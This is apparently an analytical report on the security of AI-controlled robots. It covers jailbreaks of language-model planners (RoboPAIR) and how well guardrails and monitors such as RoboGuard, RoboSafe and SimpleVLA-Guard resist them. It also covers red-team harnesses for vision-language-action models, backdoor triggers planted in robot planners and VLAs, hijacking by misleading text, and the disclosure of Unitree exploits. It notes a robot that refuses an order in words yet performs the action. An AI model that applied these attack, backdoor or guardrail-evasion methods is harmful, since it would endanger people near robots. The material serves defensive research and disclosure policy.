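The first stage uses a separate language model that never sees the user's request, so an attacker cannot prompt it directly. This model receives a few general rules, such as not harming people, and the robot's current map of nearby places and objects. It turns these into specific restrictions, such as not driving to the spot where a person is standing. The restrictions are written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen during a sequence of actions.

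The second stage is a conventional program that checks the planner's proposed actions against these restrictions. If the plan would break one, the program replaces it with a plan that complies. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this stage always enforces the restrictions it receives. The proof does not cover whether the restrictions are correct, so the robot's safety depends on the language model in the first stage.

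The RoboGuard study tested the guardrail on the Jackal's seven tasks from the RoboPAIR study, with ten phrasings of each, in three kinds of simulated environment. Without the guardrail, RoboPAIR produced unsafe plans in 92.3% of attempts and a fixed template did so in 82.3%, a gap about the same as the one across the three systems in the original study. RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's success rate to 2.3%, or to 5.2% when the attacker could see how the guardrail worked and adapt to it.

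With RoboGuard, RoboPAIR's success rate on a real Jackal fell from 100% to zero over 35 harmful requests, and the robot still completed all ten safe tasks. Each RoboGuard check used about 4,300 tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, while preparing an adaptive attack used between 20,000 and 53,000.

Ravichandran and colleagues say that RoboGuard requires, among other things, an accurate map. In one of the real-world tests, the robot had to find a person and run into them. RoboGuard could not create a restriction to protect that person until the robot had seen them and added them to its map, so it would create no such restriction for someone the robot failed to notice.

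RoboGuard does not by itself show that publishing RoboPAIR was necessary, because the same people wrote both programs and could have built the defence without releasing the attack. Publication more clearly benefited other teams, which could then use RoboPAIR to test RoboGuard and competing defences.

### Tests of guardrails by other teams

In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) repeated the test of RoboGuard with 70 attacks generated by RoboPAIR. Four succeeded (5.7%), and seven succeeded when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal decisions. Both rates are about twice those in the original test, although the numbers are small.

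Taheri and colleagues also wrote 97 longer instructions, most of which mixed ordinary chores with one harmful step. RoboGuard let 9.3% of these attacks through and handled only 16.5% of the instructions correctly, which usually meant doing the chores and refusing the harmful step. For one instruction that would have left an oven running with its door open, RoboGuard's language model wrote a restriction that forbade the robot to turn the oven off. All the harmful plans that passed RoboGuard in this study resulted from mistaken restrictions of this kind.

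Taheri and colleagues' guardrail, RuleGraph, judges each part of an instruction separately and checks plans in several stages. No attack on it succeeded, even when the attacker could see its internal decisions, and it handled 83.5% of the longer instructions correctly. The results are promising, but the developers ran the tests themselves, and zero successes in 70 attempts is compatible with a true attack success rate of about 4%. Several chatbot defences scored similarly well until outsiders designed attacks specifically for them.

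Wang and colleagues compared six guardrails that others had developed. Their simulated robot worked in a home with hazards such as fires, electric shocks and poisoning, and most attacks counted as successful only if they caused harm in the simulation. RoboGuard reduced RoboPAIR's success rate from 49.7% to 29.4%, a much weaker effect than in its developers' tests. This may be because the developers designed their tests around a vehicle moving through buildings, not a robot handling household objects.

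Another guardrail, RoboSafe, checks each action just before the robot performs it. It gave the best protection, holding RoboPAIR to a 3.4% success rate. Its developers had reported in *RoboSafe* (2025) that a role-playing jailbreak led to risky actions only 5.2% of the time, and Wang and colleagues found a similar 4.7% for an attack of that type. But few owners would keep such a guardrail switched on, because it also blocked 91% of safe instructions and made safe tasks take more than four times as long on average. Its developers had called the extra time negligible.

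Llama Guard had the best overall score when it checked only the text of each request. It wrongly blocked less than 3% of safe instructions, but 20% of attacks still led to harm. Giving Llama Guard or EMBGuard the robot's camera image made them miss more attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that an ordinary-looking room may make the guardrail less likely to flag a suspicious request. This is discouraging because whether an order to a robot is dangerous often depends on what is in the room.

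*Safety in Embodied AI*, a 2026 survey, describes other approaches, which add safety instructions to the planner's prompt or steer the model's internal processing towards safe concepts. But none of the guardrails in Wang and colleagues' comparison combines strong protection with normal usefulness. Publishing RoboPAIR helped to expose this problem and gave defenders a common test, but there is little public evidence that robot makers have adopted any of the resulting guardrails.

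### Later attacks and who uses them

Several attSeveral attack methods similar to RoboPAIR are now public. The BadRobot study attacked several other academic planners and found, among other weaknesses, that a robot may refuse an order in words and still perform the action. *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (2026) presents an attack that its developers prepare on a substitute model, and describes real-world tests with safe stand-ins for dangerous objects. Removing RoboPAIR from the internet now would therefore do little to stop an attacker.

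The documented users of RoboPAIR are mostly academic researchers, but large companies use similar methods. Robey and colleagues report that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have tested their language models with PAIR. Google's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes an internal system in which one model attacks a robot model and another rates the result. The attacks can be misleading requests, altered images or disturbances while the robot is moving. One test showed that the robot model would point to an object that was not there.

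Google based this system on its own earlier method for testing chatbots, so it probably did not need RoboPAIR. A small robot maker without a comparable testing team has more to gain from a published method, but no such company has publicly reported using RoboPAIR.

Nobody has publicly linked an injury or a crime to RoboPAIR, but such a link could be hard to find. When a robot sends its orders to a language model in the cloud, the model's supplier may have a record of them. If the model runs on the robot, the only record of a spoken order may be in the robot's logs.

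## Open test harnesses for robot policies, 2025–2026

RoboPAIR attacks the language model that plans a robot's actions. Other teams have since published red-team harnesses for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, and for related models that answer questions about physical scenes. Some test for failures with ordinary causes, such as a change in lighting, an oddly phrased request or a laptop left on the robot's table. Others simulate an attacker trying to make the robot fail.

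A list of ordinary failures helps a manufacturer more than an attacker, who gains little from knowing that a robot drops things under blue light. Ordinary failures and attacks can overlap, though, because anyone in the room can change the lighting or move a knife on purpose.

### Lighting, clutter and table height

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboART, a Google DeepMind program that predicts how well a robot policy will work in untested conditions. RoboART edits photographs instead of testing every condition on a real robot, which is slow and expensive, or building a sufficiently realistic simulator, which can take months.

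RoboART starts with pictures from the robot's cameras in normal conditions. An image-generating model changes one thing in each picture, for example by turning the table blue or adding a person beside it, and another model discards failed edits. RoboART then measures how far each edited picture is from the training pictures in the policy's internal representation, and flags it if the distance exceeds a threshold.

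The researchers set RoboART's threshold for flagging pictures so that, in normal conditions, the share flagged matches the policy's known failure rate. The predicted success rate in a new condition is one minus the share flagged. If RoboART flags 80 of 100 pictures with a blue table, the predicted success rate is 20%.

This method needs the policy's training images and access to its internals. A manufacturer has both, but an outsider usually has them only if the developer has published them.

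To check RoboART's predictions, Majumdar and colleagues ran more than 500 trials on a real robot arm that had learned to grasp objects. They tested two policies in 12 changed conditions. Each policy succeeded about 65% of the time in normal conditions. A person standing near the table made little difference to one policy, but changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut its success rate to about 10%. RoboART correctly predicted that the height would matter much more.

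The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the 12 conditions was 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second, where 1 is perfect. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for the first policy and 19 for the second. Majumdar and colleagues consider these errors roughly in line with the noise in the experiment. But with 20 trials per condition, chance alone would produce an average gap of at most about 9 points, so it probably doesn't explain all of the error for the second policy.

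The researchers then collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where RoboART had predicted one policy would do worst. After retraining, that policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions. It also succeeded two to five times as often with other lighting and backgrounds, for which it had no new data.

These gains on real hardware are large, and they are the best evidence that any of these harnesses helps defenders. But the researchers compared the retrained policy only with the original. New demonstrations in three randomly chosen conditions might have helped almost as much, especially since the benefits spread to conditions without new data. RoboART also misses anything a picture does not show, such as an object that is heavier than it looks.

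### Everyday wordings that confuse a robot

A vision-language-action model (VLA) may push a Coke can when told to "push Coke can" but fail when asked more casually. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents Q-DIG, a program that searches for wordings that make a VLA fail. A language model rewrites each instruction in eight styles, including slang and needless detail, and Q-DIG runs the VLA several times on each version. It does not need access to the VLA's internals.

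Q-DIG scores each wording of an instruction by p(1 − p), where p is the robot's success rate, so wordings on which the robot fails about half the time score highest. An instruction that always fails may be one that no person would give. In a study with 40 participants, Q-DIG's wordings had the best average rank for sounding human (1.67), ahead of plain rephrasing by a language model (2.10) and an earlier tool, Embodied Red Teaming (2.24).

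The researchers retrained three VLAs by pairing existing recordings of the tasks with the new wordings, so they needed no new demonstrations. They then tested each VLA in simulation on the original instructions and on rewordings it had not seen. The table gives the average success rates.

| VLA | Before retraining | Plain rephrasing | Embodied Red Teaming | Q-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 76.9% | 55.8% | 87.3% | 82.1% |
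| π0.5 | 76.8% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 33.9% | 42.5% | 36.8% | 49.4% |

Q-DIG helped all three models, but it was the best method for only one. Plain rephrasing did just as well for π0.5 and badly hurt OpenVLA-OFT's performance. But in a second simulator, plain rephrasing raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on unseen wordings from 37.0% to 60.5%, while Q-DIG raised it to 52.2%. A developer could reasonably try plain rephrasing first and check the result.

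Retraining made GR00T N1.6 better at handling unusual wordings, but its success rate on the original instructions fell from 77.0% to 64.8%. A warehouse that always uses the same commands would be worse off with the retrained model.

Q-DIG is of little use to an attacker. The instructions it generates still describe the intended task, and someone who can give the robot instructions has easier ways to stop it from doing its job.

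### Hazardous objects in the scene

RedVLA, a program from Peking University (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adds one object, such as a knife or a bottle, to a scene where the robot normally succeeds. It leaves the instruction unchanged and adjusts the object's position until the robot does something unsafe. This falls between searching for ordinary failures and simulating an attacker, because people do leave knives on tables, but RedVLA deliberately looks for a bad place to put one. It requires control over the scene and repeated runs of the robot, but no access to the model's internals.

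In simulation, average attack success rates for six VLAs ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5. Models that were better at normal tasks were often easier to manipulate into dangerous actions. OpenVLA-OFT completed 97.1% of its normal tasks and had an attack success rate of 90.5%, compared with 76.5% and 64.9% for the older OpenVLA. One likely reason is that a robot has to be good at reaching and grasping before it can pick up a knife by mistake.

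These rates count an attack as successful if the unsafe behaviour occurred within ten rounds of adjustment. When the researchers reran the finished scenes on the same model, a single run produced the behaviour only 46% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Scenes prepared on one model produced the behaviour on the others nearly as often, 38% to 69% of the time.

The scenes were fairly effective before any adjustment, with success rates of 39% to 57% in a single run. Adjustment added about 10 percentage points on average. RedVLA chose the starting positions by analysing where the robot moved and grasped, but a person who had watched the robot work could probably have chosen similar ones.

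The success rates are also a poor measure of severity, because knocking over a bottle and carrying a knife to the wrong place both count as unsafe behaviours. An attacker who wants to hurt someone this way must already be in the room with a dangerous object, so RedVLA probably adds little risk, though it could add more if the attacker wanted the injury to look like an accident.

Zhang and colleagues used recordings from RedVLA to train SimpleVLA-Guard, a monitor that reads a VLA's internal signals and stops the robot when it predicts danger. On tasks like those in its training data, the monitor cut the attack success rate from 90.9% to 31.4%. On two tasks left out of training, the rate fell from 98.3% to 46.7%. The monitor also lowered the robot's completion rate on harmless tasks, by about 4 percentage points for familiar tasks and 10 for unfamiliar ones.

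The monitor is a benefit of the harness, but the robot still misuses a knife in a third of such scenes, so it is not ready for a kitchen. The researchers tested the monitor only against RedVLA's own scenes, and it may do worse against an attack designed to defeat it. The monitor also needs access to the VLA's internals, while RedVLA does not, so a robot maker that rents a closed model could find these faults but could not build the monitor.

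### RedPhys and the errors it measures

RedPhys, a program from the University of Central Florida, mainly simulates attackers. It includes 12 attack methods and three defences (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026, *REDPHYS*). The researchers tested it on 13 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They used 832 questions about physical scenes, such as what a vehicle will do next or whether a robot has finished its task. The simulated attacker cannot see inside the model and gets one attempt per question.

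The table shows how often the models answered wrongly, on average, with no attack and with five of the methods.

| What the attacker changed | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.9% |
| Small regions of the picture (patch attack) | 33.0% |
| The whole picture, by visibly blending in another | 44.8% |
| An extra picture containing misleading text | 49.4% |
| The whole picture, by faint changes to its pixels | 54.6% |
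| The written question, by adding misleading text | 64.8% |

RedPhys reports the error rate under each attack as that attack's success rate. The patch attack therefore appears to succeed a third of the time, although the models made almost as many errors on untouched pictures. The patch raised the error rate by 0.1 percentage points, while the injected text raised it by 31.9. Any harness that counts every wrong answer as a success needs to compare the result with the error rate without an attack, or weak attacks will look dangerous.

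The patch result is mildly reassuring because, of the attacks in this set, a patch is the most like a sticker a stranger could put on an object. However, Zhang and colleagues cite *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* as evidence that patches can disrupt a VLA's movements, so the result does not show that patches are harmless to robots. Those patch attacks required access to the model's internals, as did all the other attacks in Zhang and colleagues' comparison that alter the pixels of a camera image. An attack that interferes with the robot's sensors did not require this access.

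Injected text did much more damage, but in this test the attacker could write directly into the model's instructions. A person with that access to a robot can often give it orders anyway. Text in the robot's surroundings is more worrying, because anyone can put up a sign. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) reports that such text can take control of autonomous systems' decisions. The nearest equivalent in RedPhys is the extra picture containing text, which raised errors about half as much as text in the question did.

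Defenders can also use RedPhys to compare protections. A defence that rewrites suspicious text reduced the error rate under injected text from 65.6% to 43.9% on the nine models tested with it, whereas two image filters made almost no difference. But the text defence did not help when the misleading words were inside a picture, so a company that tests only one kind of attack could easily buy the wrong defence.

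Larger models did not always make fewer errors from injected text. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, errors fell from 74.8% for the smallest model to 64.0% for the largest, but in its Qwen3.5 family they were 63.7% for the smallest and 64.3% for the largest. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason2, which has extra training in physical reasoning, did worst at 76.8%. None of the 13 models was among the strongest available in late 2026, and the main tests ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Newer models might do better, but reasoning alone may not help. When Lou and colleagues switched it on for one model, errors from injected text rose from 54.6% to about 67%.

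### What wrong answers leave unknown

All the RedPhys results are answers to questions about images, and no robot moved during the tests. A wrong answer could lead a robot to hit someone, but it could also have no effect. The robot's task may never require an answer to that question, the software may correct the mistake when it processes the next camera image, or a separate obstacle sensor may stop the robot. RedPhys tests one image at a time, so it cannot show how often an error lasts long enough to matter.

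Lou and colleagues asked human raters to judge what would happen if a machine acted on answers to 174 questions about driving and handling objects. The raters judged as unsafe 50.6% of the wrong answers that the attacks aimed for, compared with 5.7% of the correct answers.

Multiplying this figure by the 64.8% error rate would not give a sound estimate of how often an attack would be dangerous. The error rate counts any wrong answer, including ones the attacker did not aim for, and covers five subjects besides driving and handling objects. The multiplication would also assume that the robot acts on every answer.

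The researchers also applied the attacks digitally, so each model received exactly the altered picture. On a real robot, a printed attack would have to work despite distance, glare and the camera's viewing angle. In a rough check on one model, Lou and colleagues rotated and resized the altered pictures and changed their brightness. Text attacks worked as well as before, but one of the pixel attacks became somewhat less effective. A test with printed images and a real camera would be more informative.

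### From simulation to real robots

A harness that runs only in simulation can miss real faults and report faults that a real robot doesn't have. Srikanth and colleagues checked this for Q-DIG by giving a real arm five wordings of an instruction to push a Coke can. With the original wording, the robot succeeded in all ten simulated attempts and nine of ten real ones. Three other wordings gave similar results in both settings, but the fifth worked in four of ten simulated attempts and never on the real arm.

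After retraining with other wordings from Q-DIG, the arm succeeded with that difficult wording in seven of ten attempts. Another wording went from eight successes to nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results suggest that faults found in simulation can also occur on a physical robot and that retraining can help correct them there, but they come from one task and a few dozen attempts.

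RedVLA's hardware test was also small. Zhang and colleagues ran two VLAs on real Franka arms, using three tasks that the arms normally completed more than 90% of the time. When the researchers added a knife or cups to the scene, the arms behaved unsafely in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task. This confirms that the problem exists outside simulation, but the researchers arranged the scenes themselves for robots they knew well, so the rate in an unfamiliar home could be very different.

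VicOne, the car-security company that also handles reports about robots, has published no such comparison for its own tool. In August 2026 it released a free extension for Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator. According to VicOne (2026), developers can load a model of their own robot, apply prepared attack scenarios and see whether the robot departs from its task. The scenarios include manipulated camera images, hijacked commands and tampered policies.

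VicOne based the scenarios in its Isaac Sim extension partly on a contest it ran at DEF CON 34, a hacking conference, where 16 teams produced 25 successful solutions. The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026) says the event's robots included Reachy Mini and LeKiwi. The contest results show that skilled people could solve VicOne's challenges, but not whether the extension finds faults in other robots. VicOne's announcement gives no measured results for the extension.

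VicOne's free extension could still help small robot makers, who may not have the staff to adapt research code. The extension is partly an advertisement for Radeis, the fuller version that VicOne sells. An attacker would gain less from the extension than a manufacturer would, because it tests a simulated robot and the attacker would first need an accurate model of the target.

### The report of a robot stabbing a hand

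In October 2026, *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) reported that researchers had made a humanoid robot attack a dummy hand with a toy knife after it heard one word. The study behind the report is *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), from Binghamton University. It describes an attack on a language-model planner, not a vision-language-action (VLA) model, and it is not a test harness.

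MuTRAP plants a hidden trigger in a general language model while it is being adapted to a particular robot's work. The robot behaves normally until its instructions contain the trigger, and then the planner produces a harmful plan chosen by the attacker. The attacker must supply the training data or have access to the training process, and somebody must later give the robot the trigger, so the attack suits a dishonest supplier or employee better than a passer-by.

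The paper's claims are narrower than the news report's. Al Nahian and colleagues describe the machine as a mobile manipulation platform, meaning a robot that can move around and handle objects, not as a humanoid. Koetsier mentions a success rate of nearly 100% across various robot models, whereas the paper reports a 100% rate for one trigger and one harmful behaviour in a household simulator. For the real robot, the project's page, *Demo Videos of MuTRAP*, shows one harmful run and one normal run. These videos show that the attack can work on hardware, but not how reliably.

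Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, planted a trigger in smolVLA, an open VLA, and tested it on a real pick-and-place task. A few poisoned training examples were enough to let an attacker disable the robot on command. They also warn that open-source robotics projects place a lot of trust in data from community contributors.

RoboART, Q-DIG and RedVLA would probably not find such a trigger, because a test that changes the lighting, the phrasing or the objects on a table is unlikely to include the secret word. Robot makers therefore also need to check where their training data came from.

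### What a licence can prevent

The five harnesses differ in what an outsider needs in order to use them, and in their terms.

| Harness | Access needed | Tested on | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboART | Policy's internals and training pictures | Edited photographs and a real arm | Method and image-editing instructions |
| Q-DIG | Repeated runs of the policy | Simulation and a real arm | Prompts online; paper under a non-commercial licence |
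| RedVLA | Repeated runs and control of the scene | Simulation and real arms | Code and scenes under a non-commercial licence |
| RedPhys | Ability to change the picture or text a model receives | Still images | Public code and data |
| VicOne's extension | A simulated copy of the user's robot | No published results | Free download |

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could deliberately use RedVLA to make robots behave unsafely. Their main safeguard is a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. Their statement does not mention checking who downloads the program or warning the developers of the six VLAs before publication.

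The licence will not stop an attacker. Someone willing to injure a person is unlikely to worry about copyright, and a prankster who makes no money from the program may not be breaking the non-commercial condition. Anyone can also write a new program from the method in the paper, because copyright does not protect methods.

Manufacturers are more likely to obey RedVLA's licence than people who would misuse the tool. A company that wants to test a robot before selling it may decide that this counts as commercial use, and then either ask for permission or avoid RedVLA. The licence could therefore keep the tool from some people who could use it to make robots safer, while having almost no effect on misuse.

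A licence offers some protection against open commercial abuse. RedVLA's developers could sue a company that sold their code as an attack service, much as Fortra sued over illegal copies of Cobalt Strike. Withholding the most dangerous part, as MM-Plan's developers said they would, is a stronger safeguard because an attacker has to replace it.

RedVLA's collection of finished scenes is probably its most sensitive part, since many of the scenes work on several models. Open release is still defensible because it adds little risk. A licence that explicitly allowed manufacturers to use it for safety testing would have been better.

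### Whether gathering attacks adds risk

Lou and colleagues have made the code and data for RedPhys public. They defend the release by saying that it exposes no new attack capabilities "beyond what is already published". For the same reason, they mark the question about safeguards in their paper's conference checklist as not applicable.

This argument leaves out the work that a collection saves. Metasploit also consists largely of attacks on known flaws, yet it makes them much easier to use. Someone who wanted to try 12 attacks from separate papers would have to get each program running and prepare suitable data for it. RedPhys does this work for its users and shows which attacks succeed most often.

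RedPhys also includes a new automated component that chooses a plausible wrong answer for the attacks to aim at in each scene. Lou and colleagues list this component among their main contributions. It saves an attacker some planning, though it doesn't create a new way of altering a picture. Their statement should have discussed this instead of treating the whole platform as a collection of old material.

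RedPhys probably adds little risk. Its most effective attack is to add a misleading sentence, which requires no special software and which researchers had described by 2022. Its more technical attacks change digital images, so an attacker would first need access to the robot's camera feed or a way to make the changes work in the physical world. RedPhys does not provide access to any robot, whereas a Metasploit module works directly on a product that has the flaw it targets.

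The collection also helps robot makers decide which attack to address first. The separate papers could not do this because each used its own data and measure of success. RedPhys tested all 12 attacks on the same questions and showed that filtering text should come before buying protection against this kind of patch. There is little public evidence so far that robot makers have acted on results like these, or that anyone has used the five harnesses to cause harm, but most of the harnesses are less than a year old.

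## Unitree robots: an exploit published before the repair

In September 2025 three researchers published UniPwn, an exploit that gives its user complete control of several robots from the Chinese company Unitree, which had not yet released a repair. One of them is the Go2, the robot dog that the RoboPAIR team had jailbroken a year earlier through its language model. UniPwn bypasses the language model and exploits ordinary programming mistakes in the software that connects a new robot to its owner's Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) calls it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knows of.

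### Four months of messages

Andreas Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov first contacted Unitree on 14 May 2025. They tried LinkedIn, GitHub and many email addresses, according to BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots*. Unitree took two weeks to create an email address for security reports. The two sides discussed paying researchers for reports, but the company showed little interest in the flaws.

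On 20 July Unitree indicated that a repair might take years. The date comes from *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory on one of the flaws by AHA!, a group of hackers in Austin, Texas. Unitree stopped replying in July, and the researchers published on 20 September after waiting 129 days, 39 more than the usual deadline.

A slow repair can justify a longer deadline, but researchers will find it hard to agree on one with a company that has stopped answering. Makris also told IEEE Spectrum about bad experiences with Unitree over an earlier robot dog, the Go1, in which he had found what he considered a back door. TechBullion reproduces Unitree's explanation that the Go1 contained another company's remote-access service for customer demonstrations and that nobody had hidden it.

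### How UniPwn could spread

AHA! lists the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids as vulnerable on all firmware versions that were current at the time. An attacker has to be within Bluetooth range but does not need to own the robot. The robots' check on who is connecting was so weak that AHA! considers it no check at all.

The flaw was especially serious because a captured robot could find and take over other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range without further help from the attacker. Computer worms have spread between machines this way for decades, but these robots can also walk, and AHA! describes an attacker steering a captured robot towards others. Bluetooth's short range would then protect a warehouse full of robots only until the attacker got close enough to capture one.

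Makris warned that an attacker could also plant software that sends out data and prevents the owner from installing new firmware. A robot infected before the repair might therefore never receive it. These were predictions about what the flaw allowed, not reports of an infected fleet. The danger also depends on how many robots are close together. A worm that infects a household's only Go2 cannot spread further unless a neighbour has one too.

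AHA! estimated a severity of 7.3 out of 10 for the flaw described in its advisory, which is one of the four CVEs that make up UniPwn. The score reflects how easy an attack is and how much control over data and software it gives the attacker, not how badly the robot could hurt someone.

### What the researchers limited

The published example only restarts the robot, so a curious person who tries it on a stranger's robot is less likely to hurt anyone. However, a walking robot that suddenly restarts may fall.

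Unlike Miller and Valasek, who left out the hardest part of their Jeep attack, the UniPwn researchers published the hard part and left out only a harmful use of it. This omission does little to stop a determined attacker, because the same access allows any other command. Hackaday, a website for electronics enthusiasts, describes the exploit as comprehensively documented, and Makris had posted the encryption keys on social media in July.

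Hackaday gives the usual defence of full disclosure, that it at least lets owners protect themselves. Owners did have some options. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, advised them to keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth. He added that securing a robot properly meant hacking it, which most owners can't do.

But the researchers could have given this advice without publishing the exploit. A warning that named the four models, described the danger and included a video of a robot restarting would have given owners nearly all the information they could act on. The working code mainly helped other researchers and people who wanted full access to their own robots. It may also have put more pressure on Unitree than a video would have, and it was reasonable to want that pressure after four months with so little progress.

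### The statement and the missing repair

Unitree responded publicly on LinkedIn on 29 September, nine days after the release, saying that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. In July it had estimated that the fixes would take years, so either that estimate was far too pessimistic or Unitree was now promising too much.

The statement seems to have been at least premature, because on 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not close the flaw. AHA!'s timeline ends there, so it is unclear when, or on which models, Unitree repaired it.

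Some robots may have stayed vulnerable for much longer. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) presents a video by Benn Jordan in which a Unitree robot dog runs commands sent through its Wi-Fi setup, the part of the software that UniPwn attacks. The video came out in May 2026, eight months after the exploit. Jordan's robot may have had old firmware, but many owners never check for updates, so their robots have old firmware too.

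### Two more flaws in the Go2

Olivier Laflamme, another security researcher, had a much better experience with Unitree only weeks after UniPwn. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two more ways to take full control of a Go2, which he and a colleague found in October 2025. He wrote to Unitree on 29 October, and the company replied the next day. It asked him to test newer firmware, and by 18 November it had reproduced both attacks. On 19 November, 60 days after the release of UniPwn, it opened a Security Response Center to receive vulnerability reports.

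Laflamme had given Unitree a private link to his report, meant only for the company, but in early November a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory shared the report on social media. Laflamme believes that this researcher made an honest mistake, but somebody had passed on the link. The researcher deleted the post, but the leak shows that an embargo can fail even when a report is meant for only one company.

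Unitree released firmware with repairs on 24 February 2026, and Laflamme published two days later. He had waited 120 days, nearly as long as the UniPwn researchers. The main differences were that Unitree kept answering him and that owners could install an update when the details came out.

One of the two flaws will probably remain unrepaired on the EDU version of the Go2, which Unitree sells to researchers and developers. Laflamme attributes this to "the nature and requirements of that offering". Customers buy an EDU robot partly to run their own programs on it, and a repair that blocks intruders could also block some of those programs.

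Another problem emerged the same week. NVD, the US government's database of security flaws, describes a weakness in how Unitree encrypts its firmware updates, which appeared to affect the company's entire current range. Somebody could alter an update and the robot would still trust it, although nobody had publicly documented a way to install the altered version without the owner's knowledge. The entry links to an exploit under Makris's username. Unitree's earlier critics had thus kept publishing after the company set up its new response centre.

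### UniBLEed

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1, a humanoid robot that costs around $20,000 and weighs about 40 kilograms. He published the resulting exploit, UniBLEed, on 27 August 2026. It gives an attacker within Bluetooth range control of the computer that runs the robot's movements. Laflamme warned that an attacker could disable the robot's collision detection and that the robot could badly hurt a child if it ran into one.

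The attack combined flaws in the robot with one in Unitree's cloud service, which gave out a robot's secret key without checking who owned the robot. Unitree added the check in July, about two months after Laflamme reported the problem. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that this change stopped the published demonstration from working. An attacker would now need to already have the robot's key or an account linked to that robot.

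UniBLEed could also spread from one G1 to another, though Laflamme tested this with only two robots in one room. The cloud repair protected every G1 at once, without any action by the owners, much as Sprint's change to its mobile network had protected the Jeeps. But it did not remove the flaws inside the robot, which are harder and slower to fix (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*).

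The day after Laflamme published, The Hacker News could not find any guidance from Unitree that named a repaired version. Unitree released firmware version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, five days after publication, but nobody appears to have confirmed that it works. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), dated 4 December, says that the September version reportedly blocks the attack but that Laflamme has not checked it. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* lists versions up to 1.5.2 as vulnerable. Owners should install the update, but they have only Unitree's assurance that it is sufficient.

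Laflamme, like the UniPwn researchers, published before the firmware repair was released. His decision was easier to defend because strangers could no longer get a robot's key from the cloud.

| | UniPwn | Two Go2 flaws | UniBLEed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report to Unitree | 14 May 2025 | 29 October 2025 | About May 2026 |
| Publication | 20 September 2025 | 26 February 2026 | 27 August 2026 |
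| Repair | Promised on 29 September 2025 | Firmware on 24 February 2026 | Cloud in July 2026, firmware on 1 September |
| Outside check of the repair | Flaw still open on 7 October 2025 | Not retested by Laflamme | Firmware not checked by Laflamme |

Unitree also paid Laflamme for the work, whereas in 2025 it had only talked about such payments. Paganini quotes Laflamme's record of a $5,000 payment on 6 August, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that he earned $6,700.

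### Whether the release changed Unitree

Unitree clearly handled reports better after September 2025. Laflamme says the company was working to rebuild trust with security researchers after UniPwn, though he thought its security team badly needed more people. The release almost certainly prompted the public statement, because the statement came nine days later and referred to flaws users had discovered. It is harder to tell whether the release also led to the response centre.

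Unitree had other reasons to improve. It was preparing to sell shares in Shanghai at a valuation of about $7 billion, and investors may ask how a company deals with known flaws. Amazon began selling Unitree's humanoids in early 2026. China's disclosure rules also put duties on manufacturers, although those rules were in force long before UniPwn. Unitree had taken a small first step before UniPwn was published, by creating a security mailbox in the spring of 2025.

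Other Chinese robot makers now invite vulnerability reports too. AgiBot's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026), published on 4 September, covers its humanoids, robot dogs and cleaning robots. UBTECH, which also makes humanoids, accepts reports but has no permanent programme of payments in its disclosure policy. Perhaps the whole industry was maturing and Unitree would have changed anyway, or competitors may have seen what happened to Unitree and wanted to avoid it.

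How the researchers made contact may explain part of the difference, since a report is easier to answer quickly when it reaches the right person. Laflamme sent a demonstration video early on and dealt with a member of the security team, whom he praises by the online name "Ixonz". The UniPwn researchers began with public posts and whatever addresses they could find, because Unitree had no proper channel.

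Unitree's internal records would help settle the question. If managers approved the response centre before 20 September 2025, UniPwn can have done little more than speed it up. It would also help to know how the company treats reports from unknown researchers who set no publication date. Laflamme gave notice that he would publish the Go2 flaws, so his experience does not show that Unitree repairs flaws without a deadline.

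On present evidence, the exploit's release probably made Unitree change sooner, perhaps by many months, but the company might eventually have changed without it. Unitree's later cooperation does not justify publishing working exploits whenever a repair is slow, because a detailed public warning might have embarrassed the company nearly as much.

### Attacks, owners and the police

No source describes a criminal attack using UniPwn or UniBLEed. GCVE (2025), a public catalogue of flaws, records only a proof of concept for the UniPwn flaw described in AHA!'s advisory. That entry was last updated on 7 October 2025, less than three weeks after the release, so it doesn't rule out later attacks.

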